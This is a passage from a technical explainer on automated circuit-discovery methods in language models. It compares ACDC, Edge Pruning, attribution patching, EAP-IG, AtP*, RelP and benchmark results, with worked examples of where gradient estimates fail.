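| Prompts used in the search | ACDC: KL divergence | ACDC: time | Edge Pruning: KL divergence | Edge Pruning: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | 0.25 | 46 minutes |
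| 400 | 0.88 | 11.3 hours | 0.22 | 49 minutes |
| 100,000 | not run | not run | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so ACDC's circuits did worse than chance. On a version of the name task with only one template, the methods were much closer, and Edge Pruning was ahead mainly for very small circuits. ACDC's early results on this task also used a single template, which probably made them look better than they would on more varied text.

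Edge Pruning's running time is nearly constant partly because it runs for a fixed number of steps. When Wang, Yang and colleagues stopped it after 400 steps, the divergence was between 3.6 and 4.2. It fell below 0.3 only with the full 3,000 steps, which took about three and a half hours on their slower chip. The method also needs a lot of memory because every component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program can't keep a single running sum. Wang, Yang and colleagues measured 33 gigabytes for GPT-2 small, compared with about 5 for their own version of ACDC.

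### A circuit in a 13-billion-parameter model

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model about 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The model had to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". The researchers searched for one circuit when the prompt contained an instruction and another when it contained three solved examples, using 3,840 training expressions and 32 H100 chips.

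The instruction circuit kept 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges, and the example circuit kept 1,464. Their accuracy was close to the full model's, at 79.25% compared with 82% with the instruction, and 87.25% compared with 89.25% with the examples. The circuits gave the same answer as the full model in about 90% of cases, so the small differences in accuracy understate how often they disagree with it.

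The two circuits share 653 edges. These edges alone reached 72.5% accuracy with the instruction and 68.25% with the examples, which suggests that the model uses many of the same mechanisms in both settings. ACDC would have needed about 194 million passes to test every edge, even on just 50 prompts.

Bhaskar and colleagues didn't explain what the circuits compute. They examined one small region by hand, which led to a conjecture, and left the rest for later work. They also warned that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model produces them.

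### Faster searches since 2025

Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, sped up Edge Pruning by first discarding the edges with the lowest gradient scores, a step that takes a few seconds. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the only task and model they tested, the combination took 26 minutes instead of 49, with almost the same KL divergence (0.188 instead of 0.190). They set a lenient cutoff for the first step because some heads that matter mainly in combination with others have low scores.

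Wang, Yang and colleagues' method, PAHQ, keeps ACDC's search but makes each pass faster. Chips can compute much faster with 8-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, but ACDC fails when run entirely in 8 bits, with an AUC of 0.53 on the name task. It fails because patching a single edge often changes the output by less than an 8-bit number can represent. PAHQ therefore uses 32 bits for the head whose edge ACDC is testing and 8 bits for the other heads. Since ACDC tests edges in a known order, the program can load the next head's 32-bit weights while it works on the current one.

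PAHQ reduced an ACDC run on GPT-2 small from 99 minutes to 21. The AUC fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.96 on the name task and from 0.95 to 0.89 on the docstring task. The 0.98 for ordinary ACDC is well above the 0.869 that Conmy and colleagues reported, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. The PAHQ paper also tested the method on three larger GPT-2 models, up to GPT-2 XL, where ordinary ACDC was too slow to provide a comparison. The circuits had KL divergences between 0.85 and 0.93, again worse than a coin flip between the names.

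ACDC is now mainly a baseline. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a gradient-based method generally does best among automated methods on MIB, a shared benchmark for finding circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) ran ACDC only on its two smallest graphs, where each run took 3.4 to 5.9 hours. Only one of those runs kept 90% of the model's accuracy with the fewest edges of any method compared on unmodified models. But in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, ACDC recovered more edges of known circuits than a newer graph-learning method when the circuits had to be no larger than the true ones.

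Faster arithmetic and a better order of tests don't change the number of edges. Even if PAHQ's fivefold speedup carried over to a model the size of Chinchilla, the 2.2-year search would still take more than five months on one accelerator.

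## Attribution patching

Even the faster versions of ACDC run the model again for every edge they test. Attribution patching avoids these runs by using gradients to predict the effect of each patch. Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, based on a project he had worked on at Anthropic, presented the method as a way to explore a model and generate hypotheses. It can score every component of a model in a handful of passes, but some of its predictions are badly wrong.

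### The gradient formula

Suppose a researcher wants to replace one activation in the clean run with its value from the corrupted run. The metric, for example the logit difference, depends on this activation along some curve. Attribution patching replaces the curve with a straight line that touches it at the clean value. The slope of the line is the gradient, so the estimate is

estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient of the metric at the clean run

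When an activation is a list of numbers, as most are, the researcher multiplies each number's change by its gradient and adds the results. If a head's output changes from (1, 2) to (1.5, 1) and the gradient is (2, 0.5), the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The estimate is a first-order Taylor expansion, which is accurate if the change is small or the curve is nearly straight.

Nanda's post describes the opposite direction, in which clean activations are patched into the corrupted run. The formula is the same with the two runs exchanged, so the gradient comes from the corrupted run. The two versions can give different estimates because one linearizes the metric around the clean activations and the other around the corrupted ones.

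### Three runs for every component

The whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, store all activations and compute the metric.
2. Run a backward pass from the metric and store the gradient for every activation.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its activations.
4. For each component, multiply the change in its activation by its gradient and add up the results.

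A single backward pass produces a gradient for every activation because it works from the output to the input and calculates each layer's gradients from those of the layers after it.

If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, scoring all components on one pair of prompts takes as much compute as four forward passes. Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as many. Nanda, who made this estimate, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a researcher could patch each head at all positions together, then test single positions only for the heads that matter.

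The gap is wider for smaller components. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion nodes in Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, where each node is one neuron at one token position. At the chip speed assumed earlier, patching them one by one would take 31 years, while the passes for attribution patching would take 1.4 seconds.

The same three runs also provide what is needed to score edges. Patching an edge changes one term in the sum that enters the later component. A change in any term of a sum has the same effect as an equal change in the sum itself, so all edges into the same input share one gradient. The score of an edge is therefore

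edge score = (change in the earlier component's output) × (gradient at the later component's input)

again added up over all the numbers in the list. The model doesn't have to run again for each edge, but the program still has to do this multiplication for each one. Kramár and colleagues point out that in large models this takes more compute than the passes. For the roughly 40 million edges in a model the size of Chinchilla, the multiplications take about as much compute as five forward passes on a 100-token prompt. Scoring all the edges on 50 prompts would take about 15 seconds, compared with 2.2 years for ACDC.

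The estimates are also additive within a layer. A layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. Adding scores across layers doesn't work, because a head in layer 7 may have its effect through a head in layer 8, and the sum would count that effect twice.

### Where a straight line fits

Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on the name task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for the outputs, queries, keys and values of attention heads and for the outputs of most layers, but poorly for the first MLP layer and the residual stream as a whole. The estimates were good enough to recover the broad outline of the known circuit.

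The main problem with the residual stream is layer normalization, which rescales the stream to a standard length before it enters a component. Suppose the stream is two numbers, (1, 0) in the clean run and (0, 1) in the corrupted run, and the metric is the first number minus the second after rescaling. Both lists already have length 1, so the metric changes from 1 to −1, and the true effect is −2. But a small change to the first number in (1, 0) changes only the list's length, which rescaling undoes, so the gradient for that number is zero. The estimate therefore includes only the increase in the second number, and comes to −1.

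Nanda suggested treating the rescaling factor as a constant in the backward pass, which gives the correct −2 in this example. Kramár and colleagues worked out when this correction helps in a simple model that only rescales its input. With few exceptions, it reduces the error if the old and new streams are more than 60 degrees apart, but it often increases the error for small changes. Replacing one head's output usually changes the stream only slightly, so the correction is more useful for patches of the whole stream.

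The first MLP layer is difficult for a different reason: in GPT-2 small, it seems to work largely as an extension of the token embeddings. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, and a point partway between two of them need not be meaningful, so there is little reason to expect a linear approximation between them to be accurate.

Attribution patching can overestimate or underestimate a component's effect. Nanda worried less about overestimates, because a researcher can check the highest-scoring components with real patches and discard those that don't matter. An important component that scores near zero is a worse problem, because researchers have no reason to check it.

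### Edge attribution patching

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) turns the edge scores into a search method called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP averages each edge's score over many pairs of prompts, ranks the edges by the absolute value of that average, and keeps as many of the top edges as the researcher chooses.

"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" compares EAP with ACDC on the name, Greater-Than and docstring tasks, and scores both against circuits that people had found by hand. EAP had the highest AUC on the first two tasks. On the docstring task, ACDC did better when it used the KL divergence, but this is weak evidence about which method finds better circuits, because the docstring circuit found by hand fails at the task.

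EAP used only the task-specific metrics, because the KL divergence cannot work with a gradient at the clean run. For the logit of token t, the gradient of the divergence is

q(t) − p(t)

where p is the full model's distribution and q is the patched model's. Before any patch, the two distributions are identical, so this difference is zero for every token. The backward pass then gives a gradient of zero for every activation, and all edges score exactly zero. As Syed and colleagues explain, the divergence has its minimum at this point, and a curve is flat at its minimum. A real patch can still change the divergence a lot, which is why ACDC has no such problem. The gradient at the corrupted run is usually not zero either.

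EAP's success is surprising because its scores were not very accurate. On the docstring task, where the model is small enough to patch every edge, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, which Syed and colleagues took to mean that EAP roughly doubles the apparent size of effects. But noise alone can produce a slope below 1, and the R² and slope together imply that the estimates and the real effects have almost the same spread, so the result doesn't show that EAP inflates effects in general. It does overestimate some of them. For the edges with the most extreme errors, the metric changed quickly at first and then leveled off as the researchers moved the activation toward its corrupted value.

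However, EAP only has to rank the edges roughly in the right order to find a circuit. On the name task, the scores of edges in the known circuit had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.008 for all other edges. Only six edges outside the circuit had a score above 0.25 in absolute value. With a gap this large, the ranking can stay roughly right even if individual scores have big errors.

### When an attention weight is saturated

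An attention head computes a score for each token it can attend to and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one token's score s changes, that token's weight follows a sigmoid curve:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here s is the token's score relative to the other tokens' scores. The curve is steep around zero and nearly flat at both ends, where the weight is close to 0 or 1. A weight in either flat part is saturated.

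Suppose that s is 5 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted run. The attention weight on this token falls from 0.993 to 0.007, a change of −0.987. But the slope at s = 5 is only 0.0066, and multiplying it by the change in s, −10, gives an estimate of −0.066, about 15 times too small. Taking the gradient from the corrupted run doesn't help, because the curve is equally flat there.

The opposite error, an overestimate, occurs if the clean run is in the steep part of the curve. If s rises from 0 to 10, the weight increases by about 0.5, but the slope at zero is 0.25, so the estimated increase is 2.5. This is impossible because the weight cannot exceed 1, but a researcher would at least notice the component and check it.

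Integrated gradients, a method that other researchers developed to measure the importance of a model's inputs, deals with saturation by averaging the slope along the way from one value to the other. With infinitely many points, the average slope times the distance equals the true change exactly. A few points are often enough. Dividing the way from 5 to −5 into five equal parts and taking the slope in the middle of each gives:

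| Score s | Slope of the weight |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.250 |
| −2 | 0.105 |
| −4 | 0.018 |

The average slope is 0.0991, so the estimate is −0.991, with an error of less than half a percent. Each point requires its own forward and backward pass, so the five points take as much compute as 15 forward passes.

### Two kinds of false negative

Kramár and colleagues looked for cases in which attribution patching gives an important component a score close to zero. They found two common causes and developed a method called AtP* that corrects for both. They tested it on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

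Saturated attention mostly affects queries and keys, because these determine the attention scores. The correction, called the QK fix, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example above, it would multiply the true change of −0.987 by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. Any remaining error comes from later parts of the model.

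For queries, the program combines the corrupted queries with the clean keys, which takes about as much compute as the model's usual attention step. Keys are harder because replacing one key changes the weights for every query that can attend to it. Recomputing them separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But when one token's weight changes, the others keep their proportions, so the program can rescale them instead. For example, if three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first falls to 0.2, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.2. The time then grows only with the square of the length, as it does for ordinary attention. The complete QK fix takes less compute than two forward passes.

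The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components. If the two effects have opposite signs and similar sizes, a small error in one can cause a large relative error in their sum. For example, if the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it becomes −4.95, and the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

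The correction for this, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This removes every path through the layer. GradDrop then adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because the estimate is always zero when the dropped layer is the component's own.

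Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect in the example runs through a single later layer. Leaving out that layer gives an estimate of 5, leaving out the component's own layer gives 0, and leaving out any of the other ten gives 0.05. The final score is (5 + 10 × 0.05) / 11 = 0.5. It matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but it is now high enough for a researcher to notice the component.

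GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. For a model with 80 layers, that takes as much compute as 160 forward passes, or 81 with reuse. This is far more than the four passes of the basic method, but the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of components. Kramár and colleagues advise against using GradDrop for edges because it multiplies the work for each edge, and scoring edges separately already shows many of the paths that might cancel.

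They compared the estimates with real patches, mostly on single pairs of prompts. On one pair, which asked for the country of Barcelona or Beijing, the basic method ranked many important queries and keys of Pythia-12B far too low. Replacing these often changed the attention weights a lot. The QK fix accounted for most of the improvement in the attention layers.

GradDrop mainly helped with a few neurons that the basic method had missed. In two of the worst cases, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect, as one would expect from cancellation. A third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

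Cancellation often depends on the exact prompt, so averaging over many pairs of prompts reduces the need for GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP* for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the QK fix for attention components and the basic method for neurons. They also take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so that positive effects on some prompts don't cancel negative effects on others.

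AtP* was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of ordinary text, so it doesn't seem to depend on carefully matched prompts. But it did notably worse on the name task when the researchers patched clean activations into the corrupted run, which they could not satisfactorily explain. They used the estimates only as a first filter before real patches, so their results show how well AtP* ranks components, but not how closely it predicts the size of their effects.

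### Integrated gradients on edges

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined EAP with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, mixes the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in different proportions, runs the model on each mixture, and averages the gradients. It then multiplies this average by the same change in activation as before:

edge score = (change in the earlier component's output) × (average gradient at the later component's input)

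They used five steps, with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the clean prompt, and describe the method as five times slower than EAP. Measured in forward passes, it takes four times as much compute. The last mixture is the clean prompt itself, and the corrupted prompt needs only one forward pass, so EAP-IG takes six forward and five backward passes per pair of prompts. This is equivalent to 16 forward passes, compared with four for EAP.

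Because the mixtures differ from the clean prompt, the gradient of the KL divergence is no longer zero. EAP-IG can therefore use this metric, which applies to any task.

In the sigmoid example, averaging over many points gives the exact answer because the score itself moves in a straight line. EAP-IG instead mixes the embeddings, so the activations inside the model may not follow a straight line, and its scores are not guaranteed to approach the true effects however many steps it uses. A related method mixes the activations directly, but it has to do this layer by layer, so it needs more computation for deeper models. Hanna and colleagues found that it worked about as well as their own method, EAP-IG.

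They tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For each method, they built circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges and measured faithfulness, with 1 for the full model's performance and 0 for its performance on the corrupted prompts. The results varied a lot between tasks:

- On the name task, EAP and EAP-IG both leveled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference. Circuits based on real patches quickly exceeded 0.8.
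- When the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a profession, both methods exceeded 0.8. Real patches did better only for circuits of up to 500 edges.
- On Greater-Than, EAP-IG was about 0.1 ahead of EAP for small circuits.
- When the model had to name the country for a capital city, EAP-IG was at least 0.2 ahead at every size.
- When the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, EAP's circuits failed completely below 1,000 edges. EAP had given a low score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, without which the circuit hardly works. EAP-IG kept this edge.
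- When the model had to name a category, such as "gems" for diamonds, EAP-IG with the KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit at 2,000 edges. EAP's circuit was only halfway there, and no circuit based on real patches did as well as EAP-IG's.

The circuit's score in the last result may be misleadingly high. Hanna and colleagues suspected that the circuit lacks some heads that hurt performance. Leaving them out would raise the score but make the circuit a less accurate picture of the model.

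EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the real effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's average error was not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all the model's edges was closer to the ranking from real patches. EAP-IG was better mainly at identifying the 50 or so most important edges. Most edges hardly matter, so ranking them in the wrong order does little harm, but omitting one crucial edge can disable a whole circuit.

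Hanna and colleagues found that three steps were enough on the three tasks where they compared different numbers, and they chose five to be safe. A simpler method, which averages only the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts, did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement. It would fail in the sigmoid example, where the curve is flat at both ends and the estimate would again be −0.066. Its good results suggest that many activations in these tasks are saturated in only one of the two runs.

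EAP-IG also found circuits at least as faithful as EAP's in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. Hanna and colleagues used only 100 examples per task and left out real patches because they would have taken too long. Measuring how faithful the circuits were took longer than finding them.

### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the basic formula but replaces the gradient with a different backward-pass quantity, taken from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method distributes a model's output among its components. At each layer, a rule determines how much of the output to assign to each input, and most rules keep the total constant between layers.

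In practice, the program runs an ordinary backward pass but treats certain values as constants:

- in layer normalization, the rescaling factor
- in an attention head, the attention weights
- in an MLP's activation function, the factor by which it multiplies its input

The rule for layer normalization is the same correction that Nanda had suggested. The rule for MLPs helps with another curve, that of the activation function. In many models this function is GELU, which multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that increases with x. If x rises from −1 to 2, the output rises by 2.11. But the curve slopes slightly downward at −1, so the gradient estimate is −0.25, which has the wrong sign. The rule treats the factor as a constant 0.159, its value at −1. This gives an estimate of 0.48, which has the right sign but is still much too small.

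Relevance patching (RelP) needs two forward passes and one backward pass, like the basic method. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patches on 100 pairs of prompts for the name task, using eight models up to the size of Qwen2-7B. RelP generally did better, most strikingly for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where its correlation with the real effects was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for the basic method. The improvement was also large for the residual stream.

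Nanda had found the basic method least reliable for these components, so they are a favorable test for RelP. A correlation can also depend heavily on a few components with large effects, such as the first MLP layer. Still, with a correlation of 0.006, the basic estimates were useless for this purpose, and RelP fixed the problem without additional passes.

However, because the rule for attention heads treats the attention weights as constants, the backward pass leaves out the effect of queries and keys on those weights. In the sigmoid example, the estimate would be zero. It would also be zero for any component that matters only because it changes where a later head attends, such as the heads in the name circuit that turn attention away from the repeated name. The QK fix handles this case, so the two corrections solve different problems.

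RelP also did about as well as integrated gradients in a test of circuits made of separate features. The task was verb agreement in Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters.

For a model with 80 layers, the methods need the following amounts of compute per pair of prompts. The figures leave out the multiplications for individual edges:

| Method | Runs | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|
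| Basic attribution patching or EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4 |
| With the QK fix | the same plus new attention weights | under 6 |
| AtP* | the same plus one backward pass per layer | under 166, or under 87 with reuse |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 6 forward, 5 backward | 16 |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4 |
| Real patches of 5,120 heads at 100 positions | 512,000 forward | 512,000 |

Even AtP* takes thousands of times less compute than the real patches, so the choice between the approximations depends more on their accuracy than on their running time.

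### Results on a shared benchmark

These papers used different tasks, models and measures of success, so their results are hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its circuit section includes the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). A private set of test examples makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark.

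GPT-2 small answers 92% of the name prompts correctly but only 6% of the color questions, so there is little behavior on the color questions for a circuit to explain. Llama-3.1 scores at least 71% on every task.

The benchmark measures faithfulness as

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference and the empty circuit has all its components corrupted. For example, if the full model has a logit difference of 3, the empty circuit −3 and the circuit 2.4, the faithfulness is 5.4 / 6 = 0.9. To avoid depending on one threshold, the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plots faithfulness against size.

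Mueller and colleagues calculate two scores from this curve because researchers use faithfulness for two purposes. The area under the curve is higher when a method finds components that help with the task. The area between the curve and 1 measures how much the circuits differ from the full model, so lower is better, and a circuit that outperforms the model is penalized too. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size and another's have 1.2. The second method does better on the area under the curve (1.2 against 0.9) but worse on the area between the curve and 1 (0.2 against 0.1). A method that leaves out heads that hurt performance can therefore look better on one score and worse on the other.

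Attribution-based methods, such as attribution patching, and methods that learn masks did best at finding circuits. Attribution patching, though an approximation, thus competes well with methods that take much more compute. For a more direct check, Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do the name task with a known circuit, so that they could count how many of the circuit's edges each method found.

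A method could do badly on small circuits and still get a good overall score on the benchmark. By definition, circuits with more than half of all edges account for half of the total area in that score, while those with less than 2% account for only a fiftieth. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges, since larger ones are hard to understand.

The benchmark only covers models with up to 8 billion parameters. The study of grading in Gemma-3-27B used gradient scores to find useful edges, but it doesn't show how many important edges the scores missed. To find out, researchers would have to patch the low-scoring edges too, which takes the many passes they use gradients to avoid.

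## Which claims the cheaper methods leave untested

ACDC and attribution patching can cover far more components than causal scrubbing, partly because they check less about each one. The table compares the three methods in their usual form:

| What the method checks | Causal scrubbing | ACDC | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a node represents | Yes, by swapping in inputs that share the claimed feature | No | No |
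| Joint effects | Makes all replacements together | Tests one edge at a time, with all edges removed so far still corrupted | Scores each component alone, with everything else clean |
| Replacement inputs | Many random ones | One corrupted partner per prompt | One corrupted partner per prompt |
| Size of an effect | Exact | Exact | Linear estimate |
| Result | One score for a whole explanation | A circuit and its divergence from the model | A ranking |

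A researcher who doubts a linear estimate can get the exact value by running the real patch. A more accurate calculation would not remove the other differences, because the methods test different claims.

### What a node represents

A patch shows that a component carries something that differs between the clean and the corrupted prompt, but many things may differ. In the three-digit example, suppose the clean input is (5, 0, 7) and the corrupted one is (2, 0, 7). Replacing A's activation turns the answer from True to False, so A matters. A might encode whether the first digit exceeds 3, or whether it is odd. Of the 511 ways to divide the ten digits into two groups, 256 separate 5 from 2, and the patch is consistent with all of them.

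Causal scrubbing can distinguish many of these. If someone claims that A encodes whether the digit is odd, the test may swap in A's activation from an input that begins with 1 or 3, which changes the model's answer and lowers the score. If they claim that A encodes whether the digit exceeds 3, the test swaps in activations from inputs that begin with 4 to 9, and the answer stays the same.

Conmy and colleagues leave this step to the researcher, who can form and test ideas about each node once ACDC has found the circuit. They suggest that later work could automate it by varying the corrupted prompts. In the example, nine patches that compare 5 with every other digit would show which digits have the same effect as 5. Those patches take little computing time, but someone has to know to vary the first digit.

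This advantage of causal scrubbing is smaller in published work than it looks, because most hypotheses in the induction-head study kept the full value of every node, as ACDC does.

### Two components that can replace each other

Joint effects make a difference even when nobody asks what a node represents. Suppose part of a network computes

output = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

where a and b are the activations of two components. On the clean run, both are 1 and the output is 1. On the corrupted run, both are 0 and the output is 0. Either component is enough to keep the output at 1.

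Suppose the output is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are both 1 on the clean run and patching sets them to 0. Patching a alone gives 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 1, so the output doesn't change, and the same is true of b. Patching both lowers the output to 0. The gradients for a and b are 1 − b and 1 − a, which are both zero on the clean run, so attribution patching gives a and b a score of zero, the same as a component that does nothing.

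ACDC finds only one of the pair. If it tests a first, the output stays at 1, so ACDC removes a. When it then tests b, a is already corrupted, so the output falls to 0 and ACDC keeps b. In the opposite order, it would keep a and remove b. The finished circuit still outputs 1 on the clean prompt, so its divergence from the full model doesn't reveal that the other one is missing.

For causal scrubbing, suppose that half of the dataset consists of clean inputs and half of corrupted ones, and that the loss is the share of wrong outputs. The original model has a loss of 0, and shuffling the labels gives 0.5. Three hypotheses then score as follows:

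- "Neither component matters." Both activations come from one random input, so the output is wrong half the time. The hypothesis recovers 0% of the loss.
- "Only b matters." For a clean input, b is 1 and the output is always right. For a corrupted input, b is 0, but a comes from a random input and is 1 half the time, which makes the output wrong. The loss is 0.25, so the hypothesis recovers 50%.
- "Both matter." The output is always right, and the hypothesis recovers 100%.

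The hypothesis based on the attribution scores recovers 0%, and the one based on ACDC's circuit recovers 50%. ACDC measures outputs only on clean prompts, where the missing component makes no difference. Causal scrubbing detects the error only because the dataset also includes corrupted inputs. If a and b were 1 on every input, it would miss the error too.

Attribution patching can still find both components in this example with little computation if a researcher takes the gradients at the corrupted run, where both are 1. EAP-IG would also find them if a and b rise in proportion to the share of the clean prompt in each mixture. The gradients at its five steps would then be 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.4.

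But the corrupted run fails on the opposite structure, where the output is a × b and the model needs both components. The gradients are then 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run. Single patches on the clean run detect both components but overstate their combined effect. Each patch lowers the output by 1, for a total of 2, but patching both together lowers it by only 1.

An interaction is the difference between the joint effect of several components and the sum of their separate effects. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives what an activation patch measures and finds that it is always a mix of a component's own effect and such interactions. In the name circuit of GPT-2 small, components whose importance depends on others looked either unimportant or more important than they are. Changing the estimator or patching different units didn't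 reliably solve the problem, and each failed in predictable ways.

### AND and OR gates in GPT-2 small

Chen, Yang and colleagues study these structures systematically in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They distinguish OR gates, where any one input is enough, AND gates, where the model needs all the inputs, and ADDER gates, where each input contributes separately.

The researchers built all three gates in a one-layer transformer with two heads. In the OR gate, ACDC and Edge Pruning found one of the two heads, and EAP found neither. The head ACDC found depended on its search order, and the head Edge Pruning found depended on the starting values of the masks. When the researchers instead patched clean activations into the corrupted run, all three methods found the whole OR gate but missed heads in the AND gate as they had in the OR gate before.

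The proposed solution is to run each method in both directions. ACDC makes two patches for every edge and adds the two increases in divergence. EAP adds the gradient at the corrupted run to the gradient at the clean run, which raises its compute from about four forward passes to six per pair of prompts. Apart from a constant factor, this version of EAP is the simple two-gradient method that did almost as well as EAP-IG in earlier tests.

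Chen and colleagues compared the ordinary and combined versions on GPT-2 small, using three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. They removed each circuit from the model and measured how much performance dropped. Removing the combined circuits caused a larger drop, so those circuits had left out fewer alternative routes. The difference was largest for EAP.

The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. With 1,000 edges on the name task and 30 random seeds, any two ordinary Edge Pruning circuits differed by about 90 more edges than two combined ones. The gap was 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for EAP.

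The gates seem to reflect real structure in the name circuit. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a head that detects repeated names and one that attends to the previous token.

However, the labels depend on the search settings. An edge counts as part of an OR gate if only the search from the corrupted run finds it, so a more lenient cutoff in that search would produce more OR edges. The researchers reduced this problem by giving both searches the same number of edges, but some ADDER edges may still be mislabeled.

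A complete OR gate scores no better on a faithfulness test than a partial one, since one working input already gives the right output. For ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were hardly more faithful than the ordinary ones, and Chen and colleagues admit that this makes the combined circuits' superiority hard to demonstrate. Faithfulness did improve clearly with EAP, which misses the whole gate.

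### Backup heads and the cost of approximation

Real backups are less symmetrical than a and b, because some heads produce most of the effect until they fail. In GPT-2 small, three heads normally copy the right name to the output, and earlier work had identified eight backups. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

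Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures a head's effect once in the intact model and once with the main heads removed, then ranks heads by the increase. GPT-2 small has 141 other heads, so this takes 284 runs per prompt. Gong and colleagues compared several methods by how well they separated the eight backups from the rest, using the AUC:

- Removing one head at a time from the intact model: 0.603
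- Estimating this effect with basic attribution patching: 0.650
- Estimating it with EAP-IG: 0.581
- Estimating it with AtP\* and its GradDrop correction: 0.665
- Measuring each head's effect only after removing the main heads: 0.758
- Measuring the increase between the two states: 0.941
- Estimating this increase with AtP\*: 0.938

A method that uses less compute can fail because its estimates are inaccurate or because it measures the wrong quantity, and these numbers separate the two. On the intact model, real removals did no better than most of the gradient estimates, so inaccurate estimates explain little of the failure. Measuring how much each head's effect grows improved the AUC by 0.34 with real removals and by 0.27 with AtP\* estimates. With this measure, using the estimates instead of real removals lowered the AUC by only 0.003.

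The same check works for any important component with a low score. If a real patch has a large effect, the linear estimate was wrong, as with saturated attention or cancellation. If the real patch also has no effect, as with a and b, a better estimate won't help. ACDC's greedy search, which avoids testing all 2ⁿ subsets of *n* edges, adds a third source of error.

The AUC of 0.941 probably overstates how well conditional co-ablation performs. Earlier researchers had identified the backups by removing the main heads and observing which others took over, so a method that does something similar has an advantage. A simple measure closer to the original procedure scored higher, at 0.971. Conditional co-ablation's ranking also contains many false positives. Its average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, is 0.557, although that of AtP\* is only 0.098.

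In an experiment that doesn't depend on the earlier labels, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but held the eight highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that these could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when random heads were held instead and 0.57 when the known backups were. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage, but the ranking then identified the known backups with an AUC of only about 0.40. The result therefore depends on which heads are removed as well as on how much damage this does.

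Outside the name task, the evidence is weaker. Across 12 cases in GPT-2 small, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to a circuit worked better than adding random ones, but it worked better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight.

Conditional co-ablation also requires knowing which heads to remove first. A researcher who already understands the main route can find its backups with little compute, but someone studying a new behavior has to find the main route before looking for backups.

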